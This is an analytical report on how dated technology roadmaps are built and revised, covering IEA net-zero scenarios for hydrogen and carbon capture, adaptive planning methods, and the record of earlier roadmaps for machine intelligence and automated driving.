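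Experts' main weakness may be overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. A cost-minimising model that uses a single expert figure for each technology ignores even that narrow range, and may produce a required date that looks exact to the year.

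### Does planning backwards make people more realistic?

Psychologists have studied backward planning for everyday tasks. People tend to think they will finish sooner than they do, even when similar tasks have run late, a tendency called the planning fallacy. In *Backward planning* (2016), Wiese, Buehler and Griffin describe four experiments in which participants planned a task and then predicted when they would finish it. Some planned from the end to the beginning, some from the beginning to the end, and the rest in any order they liked.

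In all four experiments, participants who planned backwards predicted later finish times. The fourth also compared predictions with actual finish times, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Judging by participants' answers, working backwards may have drawn their attention to obstacles, interruptions and competing demands, and helped them notice steps they would otherwise have missed.

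This result probably doesn't carry over to the dates on a technology roadmap, because the participants could move their predicted finish. A team that backcasts from net zero in 2050 has already fixed its finish, so if it discovers more obstacles, it can only start earlier or shorten the steps in between. The experiments suggest that the team might make a better forecast after backcasting, but it would have to be asked for one separately from the roadmap.

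The tasks were also ones a single person could finish. A student who remembers an exam the same week can allow for it, but an electrolyser company can't tell when a port will build a terminal or a parliament will pass a subsidy. A workshop might help if the port and the ministry send people. The British participants who worked back from a nuclear-powered 2050 did raise siting and licensing, the kinds of obstacles the experiments suggest backward planners notice. It is unknown whether this made their checkpoints more accurate.

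Later dates are not always more accurate. Backward planning helped in the fourth experiment because people had been too optimistic. The IEA's solar dates were already up to 24 years too late, so a method that pushed them later would have made them less accurate.

The best historical case for working backwards is Amory Lovins's soft energy path, one of the studies from which backcasting developed. Craig and colleagues name his scenario as an exception to the forecasts that overestimated American energy use in 2000. Lovins asked how little energy a desirable future might need, while most others extended past growth. Starting from the end may have let him consider a level of demand that the trend seemed to rule out. But this is one scenario among dozens, the comparison covers only total energy use, and other advocates worked back from futures that did not happen.

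### When every step is likely but the whole plan isn't

A roadmap can fail even if each step looks safe. Suppose a plan has six successive steps, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time provided that the ones before it did. The chance that all six finish on time is

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26,*

or about one in four. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each step would need about 96%. If a late step always costs two years and later steps can't make up the time, the plan finishes 2.4 years late on average.

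Steps that run side by side cause a similar problem. A hydrogen-powered ship needs an engine, a supply of fuel and a port that can store it. If each has an even chance of being ready by the required date, and the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each is either on time or two years late, its average delay is one year, but the ship's average delay is 1.75 years because it has to wait for the slowest.

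The three are rarely independent, though. Imagine that all of them depend on a carbon price, which has a 50% chance of being introduced. With it, each has a 90% chance of being ready, and without it only 10%. Each still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all three are ready rises to

*0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365.*

If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%.

Correlation has the opposite effect on backups. If any one of three fuels would do and their chances of being ready were independent, at least one would be ready 87.5% of the time. If all three depend on the same carbon price, the figure falls to 63.5%. A roadmap that lists several alternative technologies may look safer than it is, because one change in policy can stop them all.

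Correlated steps also make an early miss more informative. In the example with the carbon price, news that the engine is ready raises the chance of the fuel being ready from 50% to 82%, and news that it is late lowers it to 18%. (The six-step calculation already allows for this, because each 80% assumes that the earlier steps were on time. An analyst who multiplies separate estimates for each step has to deal with correlation explicitly.)

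### Dates fixed by the goal, and dates that attract money

When a technology turns out to be harder than expected, forecasters change their date. A backcaster keeps the goal year and changes the required dates before it only if the quantities, lifetimes or lead times change. The IEA's roadmaps for carbon capture and solar power both set quantities for 2020. Solar power far exceeded its figure and carbon capture fell far short, but readers could not have predicted this from the dates. Convenience may also strongly influence the choice of goal year. Craig and colleagues note that energy forecasters routinely chose 2000 as an end point because it was a round number.

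Some people who publish dates have reasons to make them early. Within a month of the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence, which was to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, write that the graph behind it had little or no analytical basis and was sketched to support a policy goal. Energy experts predicted almost immediately that the project would fail, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

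A 1962 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission had more analysis behind it, but Craig and colleagues say the commission designed it to sell nuclear power stations. It combined past growth in electricity demand with optimistic estimates of nuclear costs. The optimism spread to electricity companies, which subsidised early orders. After the oil shocks, demand grew by only a few per cent a year, the plants did not get cheaper as promised, and new orders disappeared by the 1980s. The forecast was influential for years, which shows that influence can be a poor sign of accuracy.

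Promised dates can be too early even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose five equally capable teams estimate when they could finish the same plant, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of two years. The earliest of the five estimates will be about 2.3 years too early on average. A government that funds whichever team names the earliest date will therefore regularly choose an underestimate.

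### Reference-class forecasting

The standard remedy is to look at how similar projects turned out before considering the details of the plan. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who named the planning fallacy, proposed this in the 1970s, and the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed it into a procedure for large construction projects. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable past projects, called the reference class, and records how each compared with its original plan. The forecaster then places the new project in that distribution, moving it away from the middle only with good evidence that it differs from the rest.

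British transport guidance from 2004, based on Flyvbjerg's work, for example, required railway planners to add 40% to their cost estimate if they could accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% if they wanted to reduce that chance to 20%. The planners didn't have to know what would go wrong, because the percentages came from overruns on past railways, which already included the cost of strikes, bad ground and changes of government.

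The same procedure works for dates, provided that the class includes projects that nobody finished. Suppose that, of ten comparable plants, two opened on time, three opened up to five years late, and five never opened. A forecaster can give a new plant a 20% chance of opening on time and a 50% chance of opening within five years of the promised date. There is no date by which it has an 80% chance of opening. An average delay calculated from only the five finished plants would leave out the 50% chance that the new plant never opens.

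Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Projects under construction belong in a different class from projects that have only been announced, as the hydrogen plants due in 2022 showed. Companies have announced roughly 360 Mt a year of carbon capture capacity that is not yet operating. Applying the first wave's failure rate of nearly 90% to all of it implies that only about 40 Mt would be built, but companies are already building 56 Mt.

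New technologies may have no past projects to compare with. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking experts about a technology's design instead of its future cost. They rate how complex its parts are and how much it must be customised for each site, and the analyst looks up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Experts can make these judgements reliably, but the method gives a rate of cost reduction for each doubling of experience, not a date.

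A reference class can also mislead when conditions change. In 2010, a class of older power technologies would probably have put solar power's milestones even later than the IEA did. Meng and colleagues found that models based on past trends were too pessimistic for much the same reason. The method helps correct planners who wrongly believe their project is exceptional, but it will give inaccurate dates for the few exceptional projects.

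Odenweller and colleagues came close to this procedure when they used the growth of wind and solar power to judge the required dates for hydrogen. They kept the requirement and separately estimated how likely the world was to meet it. Such a forecast can be added to any backcast without changing the goal. If the forecast chance of meeting a required date is 10%, a pipeline company can wait before it builds, and a government that still wants to reach the goal can see how much more it would have to do.

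## What do roadmap makers do when a technology falls behind?

When a technology falls behind, roadmap makers can move its target date, plan faster progress in the time left, substitute another technology, relax the goal, or abandon the roadmap. Most revisions combine several of these responses. Anyone who relied on the old dates needs to know which ones were used, because each puts the burden of the delay on different people.

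### Five ways to absorb the same delay

In the IEA's 2025 figures, as reported by Argus Media, hydrogen production has to grow from 0.7 Mt to 123 Mt in 2035, which requires growth of 60% a year over eleven years. If production stays at 0.7 Mt until 2029, only six years remain, and meeting the 2035 target requires faster growth.

| Response | Low-emissions hydrogen | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
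| Move the date | 123 Mt in 2040, at 60% a year | Ships and factories that need the hydrogen wait five years too |
| Steepen the path | 123 Mt in 2035, at 137% a year | Nothing, if the industry can grow that fast |
| Substitute another technology | 12 Mt in 2035, at 60% a year | Batteries, biofuels or something else must do the work of 111 Mt |
| Relax the goal | 12 Mt in 2035, at 60% a year | Emissions are higher by roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
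| Abandon the roadmap | No required quantity | Suppliers and customers lose their common schedule |

(The extra billion tonnes assumes that users make the missing hydrogen from natural gas without capturing the carbon.)

Steepening the path is the easiest change to make on paper, because only the growth rate is different. If the original path took T years and the industry loses d of them, then

*new growth factor = old growth factor^(T/(T − d)),*

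where the growth factor is 1.6 for growth of 60%. Losing one year raises the required growth from 60% to 68%. Further lost years raise it to 78%, 91%, 109% and then 137%. An agency that revises its roadmap every year, and loses a year each time, will therefore find each edition only a little harder than the last to begin with. By the time the growth rate looks plainly impossible, much of the time for choosing an alternative has gone.

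A steeper path also leaves less time to learn from the first plants. With the five-year lead time used earlier, little more than 1% of the industry is already running when investors order the last plants, down from about 10%.

Assuming no growth until 2029 is pessimistic, since developers have already built or committed money to plants that would produce about 4 Mt a year by 2030. But even if all of these plants operate as planned, production would have to nearly double every year from 2030 to reach 123 Mt on time.

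### How the IEA revised its net-zero scenario

The NZE Scenario illustrates these choices well because the agency has updated it every year since 2021. The table compares its editions. Gt means gigatonnes, or billions of tonnes.

| | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Low-emissions hydrogen in 2030 | 150 Mt (2021) | 70 Mt (2023) |
| Low-emissions hydrogen in 2035 | 150 Mt (2023) | 123 Mt (2025) |
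| Carbon dioxide captured in 2030 | over 1.6 Gt (2021) | about 1 Gt (2023) |
| Share of emissions cuts in 2050 from technologies still under development | almost half (2021) | around 35% (2023) |
| Peak warming | about 1.5 °C (2021) | about 1.65 °C (2025), about 1.7 °C (2026) |
| Year of net zero | 2050 (2021) | 2050 (2026) |

In 2023 the IEA mostly replaced technologies that had fallen behind with others. It gave hydrogen and carbon capture smaller roles than in 2021, especially in the near term, because the technologies and their markets had developed more slowly than it had envisaged and the prospects for electrification had improved. Solar power and electric cars now provided a third of the emissions cuts up to 2030. This required solar capacity to grow fivefold and electric cars to make up more than 65% of car sales by 2030. The IEA had some grounds for this confidence, since the solar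 and battery factories companies had announced would be enough if all were built. It also lowered its figures for new wind power and raised those for nuclear power, citing recent government support for nuclear.

The fall from almost half to 35% in the table could have two causes. Some technologies reached the market, and the agency credits progress in areas such as battery chemistry. The scenario also used less hydrogen and carbon capture, and relying less on an unfinished technology lowers the share even if that technology has not improved.

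In 2025 the agency revised both down again. Hauber (2026), in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage (CCUS)*, puts carbon capture's contribution at less than 5% by 2050 and describes a "multi-year downgrading". Hauber writes for IEEFA, a think tank that has long criticized carbon capture, but the IEA's own figures also show the downgrading. Even the reduced requirement is far out of reach, because capturing 1 Gt in 2030 would take about fifteen times the world's capacity in mid-2026.

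The hydrogen table in the 2025 Outlook, as Argus Media reproduces it, gives quantities for 2035 and 2050 but none for 2030. Agencies commonly move their checkpoints to later years as time passes, but this makes the slip harder to see, because a reader who wants to know what happened to the 70 Mt due in 2030 has to go back to an older edition.

The 2026 edition relies still more on electricity. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, electricity's share of the energy that consumers use rises from 23% in 2025 to 35% in 2035 in the NZE Scenario. That is 1.2 percentage points a year, twice the pace in the Stated Policies Scenario, where the share reaches 29%. Investment in electrification would have to average around $800 billion a year, nearly three times its recent level. The IEA warns that too little spending on grids and storage could slow electrification, so replacing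 hydrogen with electricity shifts much of the difficulty to the grid.

### Dates that moved and paths that steepened

Some dates did move. The 2021 edition ruled out approving new coal plants without carbon capture, effective immediately, while the 2023 edition allows every plant that was under construction at the start of 2023, which moved the cutoff by about a year and a half. The 2021 edition also ruled out new oil and gas fields beyond those companies had already approved, but the 2023 and 2026 editions rule out only new conventional projects with long lead times.

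The agency was more open about energy access. In the first NZE Scenario, everyone had electricity and clean cooking by 2030, the target year in the United Nations' development goals. The separate access scenario of 2025 moved the date to 2035 for electricity and 2040 for clean cooking. In Scoop's *Big Miss By The IEA In Latest WEO Report*, the Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, accuses the agency of "shockingly" ditching the UN's date. The IEA based the new dates on proven measures and past rates of progress, whereas for climate it kept the date and recalculated the path.

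That path has become steeper. In the 2021 edition, energy emissions fell from about 34 Gt in 2020 to about 21 Gt in 2030, or by 1.3 Gt a year. The IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*, the NZE chapter of the 2025 Outlook, starts from 38 Gt in 2024 and reaches around 18 Gt in 2035, a fall of 1.8 Gt a year. If emissions fell in a straight line, they would pass 21 Gt in about 2033, three years later than in the 2021 edition. To return to the original path by 2030, they would have to fall by nearly 3 Gt a year. The agency chose a rate between the original 1.3 Gt and the 3 Gt needed to catch up, and the remaining delay adds to the warming in its scenario.

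### Keeping 2050 while the temperature rises

The first NZE Scenario had about an even chance of holding warming to 1.5 °C without going above it on the way. In the 2024 edition, warming peaked just below 1.6 °C around 2040. In the 2025 edition, it peaked at about 1.65 °C around 2050, although the year of net zero had not changed. The IEA acknowledges that the scenario is "no longer a limited-overshoot scenario". Climate scientists use "limited overshoot" for pathways that exceed 1.5 °C by no more than about 0.1 °C.

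The 2021 goal of holding warming at 1.5 °C has therefore become, in substance, a goal of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 after several decades above it. That return depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air with technologies the agency calls "expensive and unproven at scale".

A simple calculation shows what the agency gains by holding on to 2050. Suppose emissions are E a year and fall in a straight line to zero over T years. Their total is ET/2. If the fall starts d years late but still ends on time, the total is

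*E × d + E × (T − d)/2 = E × (T + d)/2,*

so each lost year adds E/2. If the end date moves back as well, each lost year adds a full E. With emissions of 38 Gt a year, a delay of five years adds 95 Gt when the end stays at 2050 and 190 Gt when it moves to 2055. Using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC's) estimate of about 0.45 °C for every thousand gigatonnes, that is 0.04 °C or 0.09 °C. Keeping the end year halves the damage, provided that countries really follow the steeper path. If they don't, the only thing the roadmap has gained is a lower number in its table.

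(The NZE Scenario's peak rose by about 0.15 °C between 2021 and 2025, much more than four lost years would add in this calculation. Emissions were also growing over that time, and the agency's models include other gases.)

In *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, a page updated in 2026, the IEA says it kept 2050 as the scenario's end point to show where efforts towards the 1.5 °C goal stand and how much more they would need. The scenario also keeps warming within the Paris Agreement's upper limit of well below 2 °C throughout the century. Faster cuts now also reduce the amount of carbon dioxide that has to be removed later.

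The scenario temperatures give this case some support. In 2050, warming is 2 °C in the Current Policies Scenario and just below 1.7 °C in the NZE Scenario. By 2100, it is around 2.9 °C under Current Policies and below 1.5 °C under NZE. A government that gave up on the NZE path because warming would exceed 1.5 °C in the 2030s would lose most of the benefit, which comes after 2050.

Other analysts have concluded that the goal is lost. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, subtitled its 2026 outlook "How the World Lost the Goal of 1.5°C", and REGlobal reports that the outlook concludes the goal is "no longer plausible". The institute and the IEA agree that warming will exceed 1.5 °C. They differ mainly over whether returning below that level by 2100 would count as success, and an energy model can't settle that because it depends on what the goal means.

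The agency has never said what would make it abandon its 2050 date for net zero. It can always recalculate the required growth rates, so even in 2045 it could still produce a path to net zero by 2050, though no country could follow it. Such a scenario shows how much effort the goal would take, but its continued publication is not evidence that the goal is still achievable.

Roadmap makers may mention a scenario less often long before they withdraw it. In *IEA*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Evans and Nam (2025) counted how often the Outlook mentions each scenario per 100 pages and found that mentions of the NZE Scenario were declining. The same Outlook brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which the agency had dropped in 2020 because it found such a future "difficult to imagine". Evans and Nam attribute its return to heavy pressure from the United States, which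 pays about 14% of the agency's budget. The count can't show why attention to net zero declined, but it suggests that a roadmap can lose influence while its dates are still published.

### Do promised technologies excuse delay?

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson of Lancaster University argue that problems begin before anyone revises a roadmap. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), they divide the history of climate targets into five phases. Politicians first spoke of stabilising the climate, then of percentage cuts in emissions, concentrations in the air, a total carbon budget and finally a temperature. McLaren and Markusson argue that targets, computer models and promised technologies developed together in each phase. The promised technologies ranged from nuclear power through carbon capture to large-scale removal of carbon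 dioxide.

McLaren and Markusson argue that a promised technology makes a distant target look affordable, because models can include heavy use of it in later decades. Governments can then meet the target on paper while cutting emissions less today. When the technology fails to appear, a new target and a new promise replace the old ones, but the emissions from the years of waiting remain in the atmosphere. They call this pattern prevarication. It doesn't require dishonesty, since a modeller who enters a reasonable cost for carbon capture in 2040 and a minister who reads the result can both be acting in good faith.

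Under a 2009 European directive, for example, operators of large new power stations had to assess whether they could add carbon capture later and, if they could, leave space for the equipment. A company could therefore get permission for a fossil-fuel station based on a technology it might never install. It is hard to show that the promise of carbon capture caused the emissions, because governments wanted the electricity and might have approved the stations anyway, and nobody can observe what climate policy would have been without that promise.

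The IEA's scenarios fit the argument only in part. The agency's goals for 2050 became stricter between 2006 and 2021 while actual emissions kept rising, as McLaren and Markusson would expect. But when hydrogen and carbon capture fell behind after 2021, the agency relied less on them and more on solar power and electric cars, which people could already buy. The pattern McLaren and Markusson describe reappears in the agency's plans for the years after 2050, which now rely more on carbon removal, an unproven technology outside the energy system, to bring the temperature back down.

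A rule against including promised technologies in roadmaps would have excluded solar power, which was once one of them. It is more useful to judge a roadmap by what it requires people to do while they wait. A roadmap that relies on carbon removal in 2060 gives little excuse for delay if it still requires the steepest feasible emissions cuts before then. McLaren and Markusson's objection applies in full if cuts in the 2020s shrink whenever the expected amount of removal rises.

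### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

The IEA revises its scenario after seeing what has happened. Planners can also decide beforehand which events would make them change course. The simplest way of doing so is assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army around 1990. It starts from a plan that already exists and has five steps:

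1. List the assumptions in the plan, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing, so that the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, so that they could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. For each of these, choose a signpost, which is an observation fixed in advance that shows whether the assumption still holds.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
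5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Europe's 2009 carbon capture programme would have been a good candidate for assumption-based planning. Its applicants assumed a carbon price of at least €20 a tonne. That assumption was load-bearing, because the plants had no other reward for storing carbon dioxide, and vulnerable, because the price depended on a market that governments had only recently created. The signpost might have been a price below €15 for six months. As a shaping action, governments could have set a minimum price, as Britain did for its power stations in 2013. As a hedge, they could have promised developers a fixed payment for each tonne stored if the market price was too low.

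The signpost would have appeared by 2011. That was too late to order new plants for 2015, but early enough to change the terms of NER300, the second fund, whose own money depended on the carbon price. The example is easier in hindsight than it would have been in 2009, when a planning team might have listed thirty assumptions and worried most about leaks from the storage sites.

Assumption-based planning tests a single plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and three Dutch colleagues, describes a way to prepare several. They developed it for water management, where planners have to build for a sea level that nobody can predict. Planners first state their objectives and the uncertainties, and list possible actions. They then work out each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives. A dike, for example, might be high enough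 for a rise of up to 40 centimetres. They ask when each scenario reaches those conditions only after identifying them, so the action's "sell-by date" varies by scenario.

Planners then draw the sequences of actions as a map like a metro plan. Each line is an action that ends at its sell-by date, and the stations are the points where planners can change to another line. Some lines lead to dead ends because an early choice has made later ones impossible or too expensive. The planners pick a few preferred routes, decide what to do now to keep them open, and set the signposts and triggers for changing. Haasnoot and her colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Actions included letting the water rise higher and growing crops that tolerate drought or salt.

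Suppose that the dike's replacement takes 15 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year from 2020, it will reach 40 centimetres in 2060, so the planners must decide by 2045. At 5 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 2100, and they must decide by 2085. They don't need to know the rate today, because they can make a rise of 25 centimetres their trigger. In the faster case, this leaves them exactly the 15 years they need. In the slower case, they will decide in 2070, 15 years earlier than necessary.

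The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding, works similarly. Its managers monitor sea level and other indicators, review the plan regularly, and change its dates if the evidence changes. In 2023 they moved the deadline for raising the river defences in central London from 2065 to 2050. An adaptive plan can therefore have required dates, and revising them doesn't necessarily mean anyone has failed.

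### Signposts and branch points for technology

A technology roadmap can use the same idea by adding branch points, which are dates when its users choose between routes based on the signposts. Suppose a country needs 1 Mt of low-emissions hydrogen in 2035 for its steelworks. Hydrogen plants take five years from decision to operation, and electric equipment that would avoid the need for hydrogen takes four. The hydrogen investors therefore have to decide by the end of 2030, and the steelworks have one more year to choose electric equipment. The roadmap could specify that the steelworks will order electric equipment in 2031 if the hydrogen plants with a final investment decision by the end of 2030 would supply less than 0.8 Mt.

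A branch point is only useful if its signpost is well chosen. Hydrogen production in 2030 would be a bad signpost because it would still be small even if all were going well. Announcements would be worse, since they kept growing while hardly anyone built plants. Investment decisions would be better because they come early enough and commit real money, but plants that have passed this stage can still be late, so the country would need to allow a margin. For carbon capture, a count of running projects in 2015 would have led planners to carry on.

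Preparing an alternative costs money that may be wasted. If keeping the electric route open costs $20 million, and not having it when the hydrogen is late would cost $200 million, the steelworks should pay to keep it open whenever the chance of a delay is above 10%. Most planners would put the chance much higher, given how hydrogen projects have fared so far. For a technology with a better record and an expensive alternative, the same calculation can favour relying on a single route.

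Branch points can also make a technology less likely to arrive on time. In the earlier chip example, a toolmaker should invest only if it sees more than a 40% chance that all its partners will be ready, and it estimates that chance at 60%. If it also believes there is a 35% chance that the industry will leave the route at the next branch point, its estimate falls to 39% and it should stay out. The industry then becomes more likely to leave the route. Roadmap makers who want to coordinate investors therefore have good reason to include few branch points and to state precisely what would justify leaving the route at each one.

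Another weakness is that a government may keep the date of a decision after dropping the trial meant to inform it, as Britain did with home heating. In 2021 the government said it would decide in 2026 whether hydrogen should replace natural gas in home boilers. In the meantime it would support heat pumps, which it expected to need whatever it decided. The decision was to draw on a trial that supplied a whole village with hydrogen. Residents objected to the plan for the first village, near Ellesmere Port, and the government dropped it in July 2023. It dropped the second, in Redcar, that December because the local hydrogen supply would not be ready. Ministers kept the 2026 date and said they would use evidence from a smaller trial in Scotland and from schemes elsewhere in Europe.

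The signpost had failed for the same reason the technology was in doubt, and roadmap makers should specify what to conclude when that happens. If a missing result only postpones the choice, supporters of a late technology gain time by not producing the evidence. A stricter rule would count a trial that has not started by a given date as a negative result. This would sometimes reject a technology because of a delay unrelated to its merits, but households and gas companies would know which pipes and boilers to stop buying.

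## How did earlier dated roadmaps for AI and automation turn out?

In 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan with target dates for developing machine intelligence. The plan started from three military applications: a scout vehicle that drives itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system that helps the commander of an aircraft carrier group plan battles. DARPA worked back from these to the vision, speech, language and reasoning they would need, and then to the computers and chips.

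The plan was only partly a backcast, because DARPA also based its near-term goals on technology that already looked credible. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes applications that matched likely capabilities and would interest the armed services. The needs of those applications then determined many of the technical benchmarks, such as the size of a speech vocabulary.

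### Machine intelligence by 1993

The scout vehicle was to cross up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h. A university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same calculations would have to run 15,000 times faster, and open country is harder to interpret than a corridor. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. Elsewhere in the plan, it gave a figure of a trillion instructions a second for the long-range objectives. The vehicle's computing hardware had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and use less than a kilowatt.

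To find its way, the vehicle also needed an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. DARPA estimated that this system would need 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

The plan gives many of these requirements a year:

| Objective | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processor doing 1 billion operations a second | 1986 | Carnegie Mellon's Warp did about 100 million; its successor passed a billion around 1990 |
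| Recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker | 1988 | Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx did it in 1988, without having to adapt |
| Hold a conversation with a user about a planning task | 1990 | About 32 years late, with chatbots |
| Signal processor doing 1 trillion operations a second | about 1990 | A room-sized supercomputer reached this speed in 1996 |
| Recognise sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker | 1992 | Roughly met by 1993, for newspaper text read aloud |
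| Carry out visual reconnaissance in a changing environment | 1992 | Not met in the programme |

Speech recognition came closest to meeting its dates. Researchers could test every new program on the same recordings and count the wrong words. The best systems of 1993 got about one word in eight wrong with a 20,000-word vocabulary. Programs for understanding text did much worse. DARPA wanted them to pick out the key events in a message with at least 95% accuracy, but in evaluations in the early 1990s the best programs found only about half the details in short news reports.

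In 1985, DARPA's autonomous vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at just over 3 km/h. By 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h on an empty road, but shadows and mud still caused errors, and DARPA wound the project down soon afterwards. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never became standard equipment. The Pacific Fleet used an expert system for planning, but it was much more limited than the battle manager DARPA had described.

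DARPA's Strategic Computing programme lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. In *Strategic Computing*, a history written with Philip Shiman, Roland (2002) attributes the programme's disappointments to a "failure to connect". DARPA had expected researchers to supply general-purpose AI tools to the companies building the applications, but the tools came late or didn't suit the job, so the companies used their own. Roland also describes a "tyranny of the demonstration", in which the builders of the programme's autonomous vehicle had to show visitors progress on a fixed schedule. This encouraged them to tune the software to one test road instead of solving the general problem. The dates influenced what people worked on, but in this case the effect was partly harmful.

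A self-driving vehicle crossed open country in October 2005, when Stanford University's Stanley won a DARPA race over 212 km of desert at an average of about 31 km/h. Its six processors could carry out very roughly ten billion instructions a second, at the bottom of DARPA's 1983 range. DARPA's estimate of computing power was therefore quite good, but it was little help in predicting the date. Stanley also had an easier task, because the organisers gave it a route marked out by satellite coordinates and it used laser scanners for much of what DARPA had planned to do with vision.

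Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the industry ministry launched in 1982 with a similar ten-year horizon, met more of its hardware goal. It aimed for a machine that could draw between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, and by 1992 its computers had reached roughly the lower figure. But its planners also hoped for 90% accurate machine translation, and logical inference worked poorly for that. Few customers wanted the specialized computers once ordinary ones had caught up, and in 1992 the ministry made the software free to anyone. Good machine translation arrived more than twenty years later, from neural networks that learned from translated text.

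### Automated driving

The European Road Transport Research Advisory Council (ERTRAC), a body of carmakers, suppliers, researchers and public authorities, published roadmaps for automated driving in 2015, 2017 and 2019. The roadmaps use the engineers' scale of automation, which runs from Level 0, an ordinary car, to Level 5, a car that needs no driver anywhere. The dates vary between editions and types of vehicle, so the table gives approximate dates for passenger cars.

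| Level | What the driver does | Roadmap date | State at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watches the road throughout | Already arriving | Common |
| 3 | May look away, but takes over when asked | By about 2020 | A few models, in limited conditions |
| 4, on motorways | Nothing, while the car stays within set conditions | First half of the 2020s | No private car on general sale |
| 5 | Nothing, anywhere | Around 2030 | None |

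Level 3 seemed to be on time in 2017, when Audi presented a car that could drive itself in traffic jams. Audi never activated the feature and dropped it in 2020. Honda leased about a hundred Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes began selling its system in Germany in 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. International rules for such systems took effect only in 2021, so part of the delay was legal. Demand was also weak. In January 2026 Mercedes left the system out of its revised S-Class, which shows that a milestone a roadmap treats as permanent can be reached and then reversed.

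Level 4 driving reached the public in taxis instead of private cars. The American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several cities. Chinese companies run similar services. Europe, the subject of ERTRAC's roadmaps, still had little more than trials. A taxi company can map one city in detail, maintain expensive sensors and have staff help a car that gets stuck, none of which is practical for a car that a family drives on holiday. Waymo also started on city streets and didn't offer the public motorway trips until November 2025, whereas most carmakers had expected private cars to drive themselves on motorways first and in cities later.

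The automation level alone was a poor guide for planning, because Level 4 arrived in taxis before it arrived in private cars. A city transport department that expected nothing at Level 4 until private cars could handle motorways would have been surprised by the taxis. If an insurer had expected millions of private Level 4 cars by 2025, its date would have been too early.

### The 2019 roadmap for American AI research

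*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) sets out goals for 2040 that came from a series of workshops. Most goals have milestones after five, ten and fifteen years, or about 2024, 2029 and 2034. These are required dates in a loose sense. Workshop participants described them as steps toward each goal, and said the whole plan needed substantial federal funding for twenty years.

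Many of the milestones can't be scored. By 2024, for example, AI systems were to "take ethical requirements and contextual clues into consideration" when pursuing their goals, which could describe almost any chatbot or none. Others have numbers that nobody collects. Users were to carry out at least 20% of the maintenance and extension of AI systems by 2024, simply by interacting with them, and 80% by 2029. The following are clear enough to compare with events:

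| Milestone | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extended dialogue on one topic | 2024 | Early: ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Models that use scientific knowledge and clearly beat physical models, in several fields | 2024 | About on time in weather forecasting |
| Robots that learn complex tasks by demonstration and practice, starting with manipulation and assembly | 2024 | About on time in laboratories, late in ordinary use |
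| Concise, understandable explanations of a system's reasons for its actions | 2024 | Fluent explanations early, reliable ones late |
| Dialogue that changes topic and returns to earlier conversations | 2034 | Early by about ten years |
| Read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare new teaching materials | 2034 | Early by about ten years |

Gil and Selman placed robot manipulation five years before broadly competent conversational agents, because they thought robotics would be the first field to find good internal representations for its tasks. The conversational agents came first, and although several laboratories had robots by 2024 that could fold laundry after learning from human demonstrations, hardly anyone could buy one that did so reliably in an ordinary home.

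Developers also built chatbots without many of the steps that were supposed to come first. Workshop participants wanted researchers to build large, open collections of facts in a form that machines could reason with, at first with help from expert curators. They expected AI systems to combine separate modules for memory, analogy and causal reasoning. Language models instead picked up facts and a good deal of reasoning by learning to predict ordinary text. Several of the roadmap's milestones were therefore not necessary for conversation, though they may still be necessary for systems that can identify gaps in their own knowledge.

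Progress on the weather milestone also came from a different method than expected. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast the weather more accurately than Europe's leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. GraphCast learned from decades of past weather, whereas the workshop participants had imagined that developers would write the laws of physics into the system. Scientists had, however, used a physical model to reconstruct the weather record it learned from.

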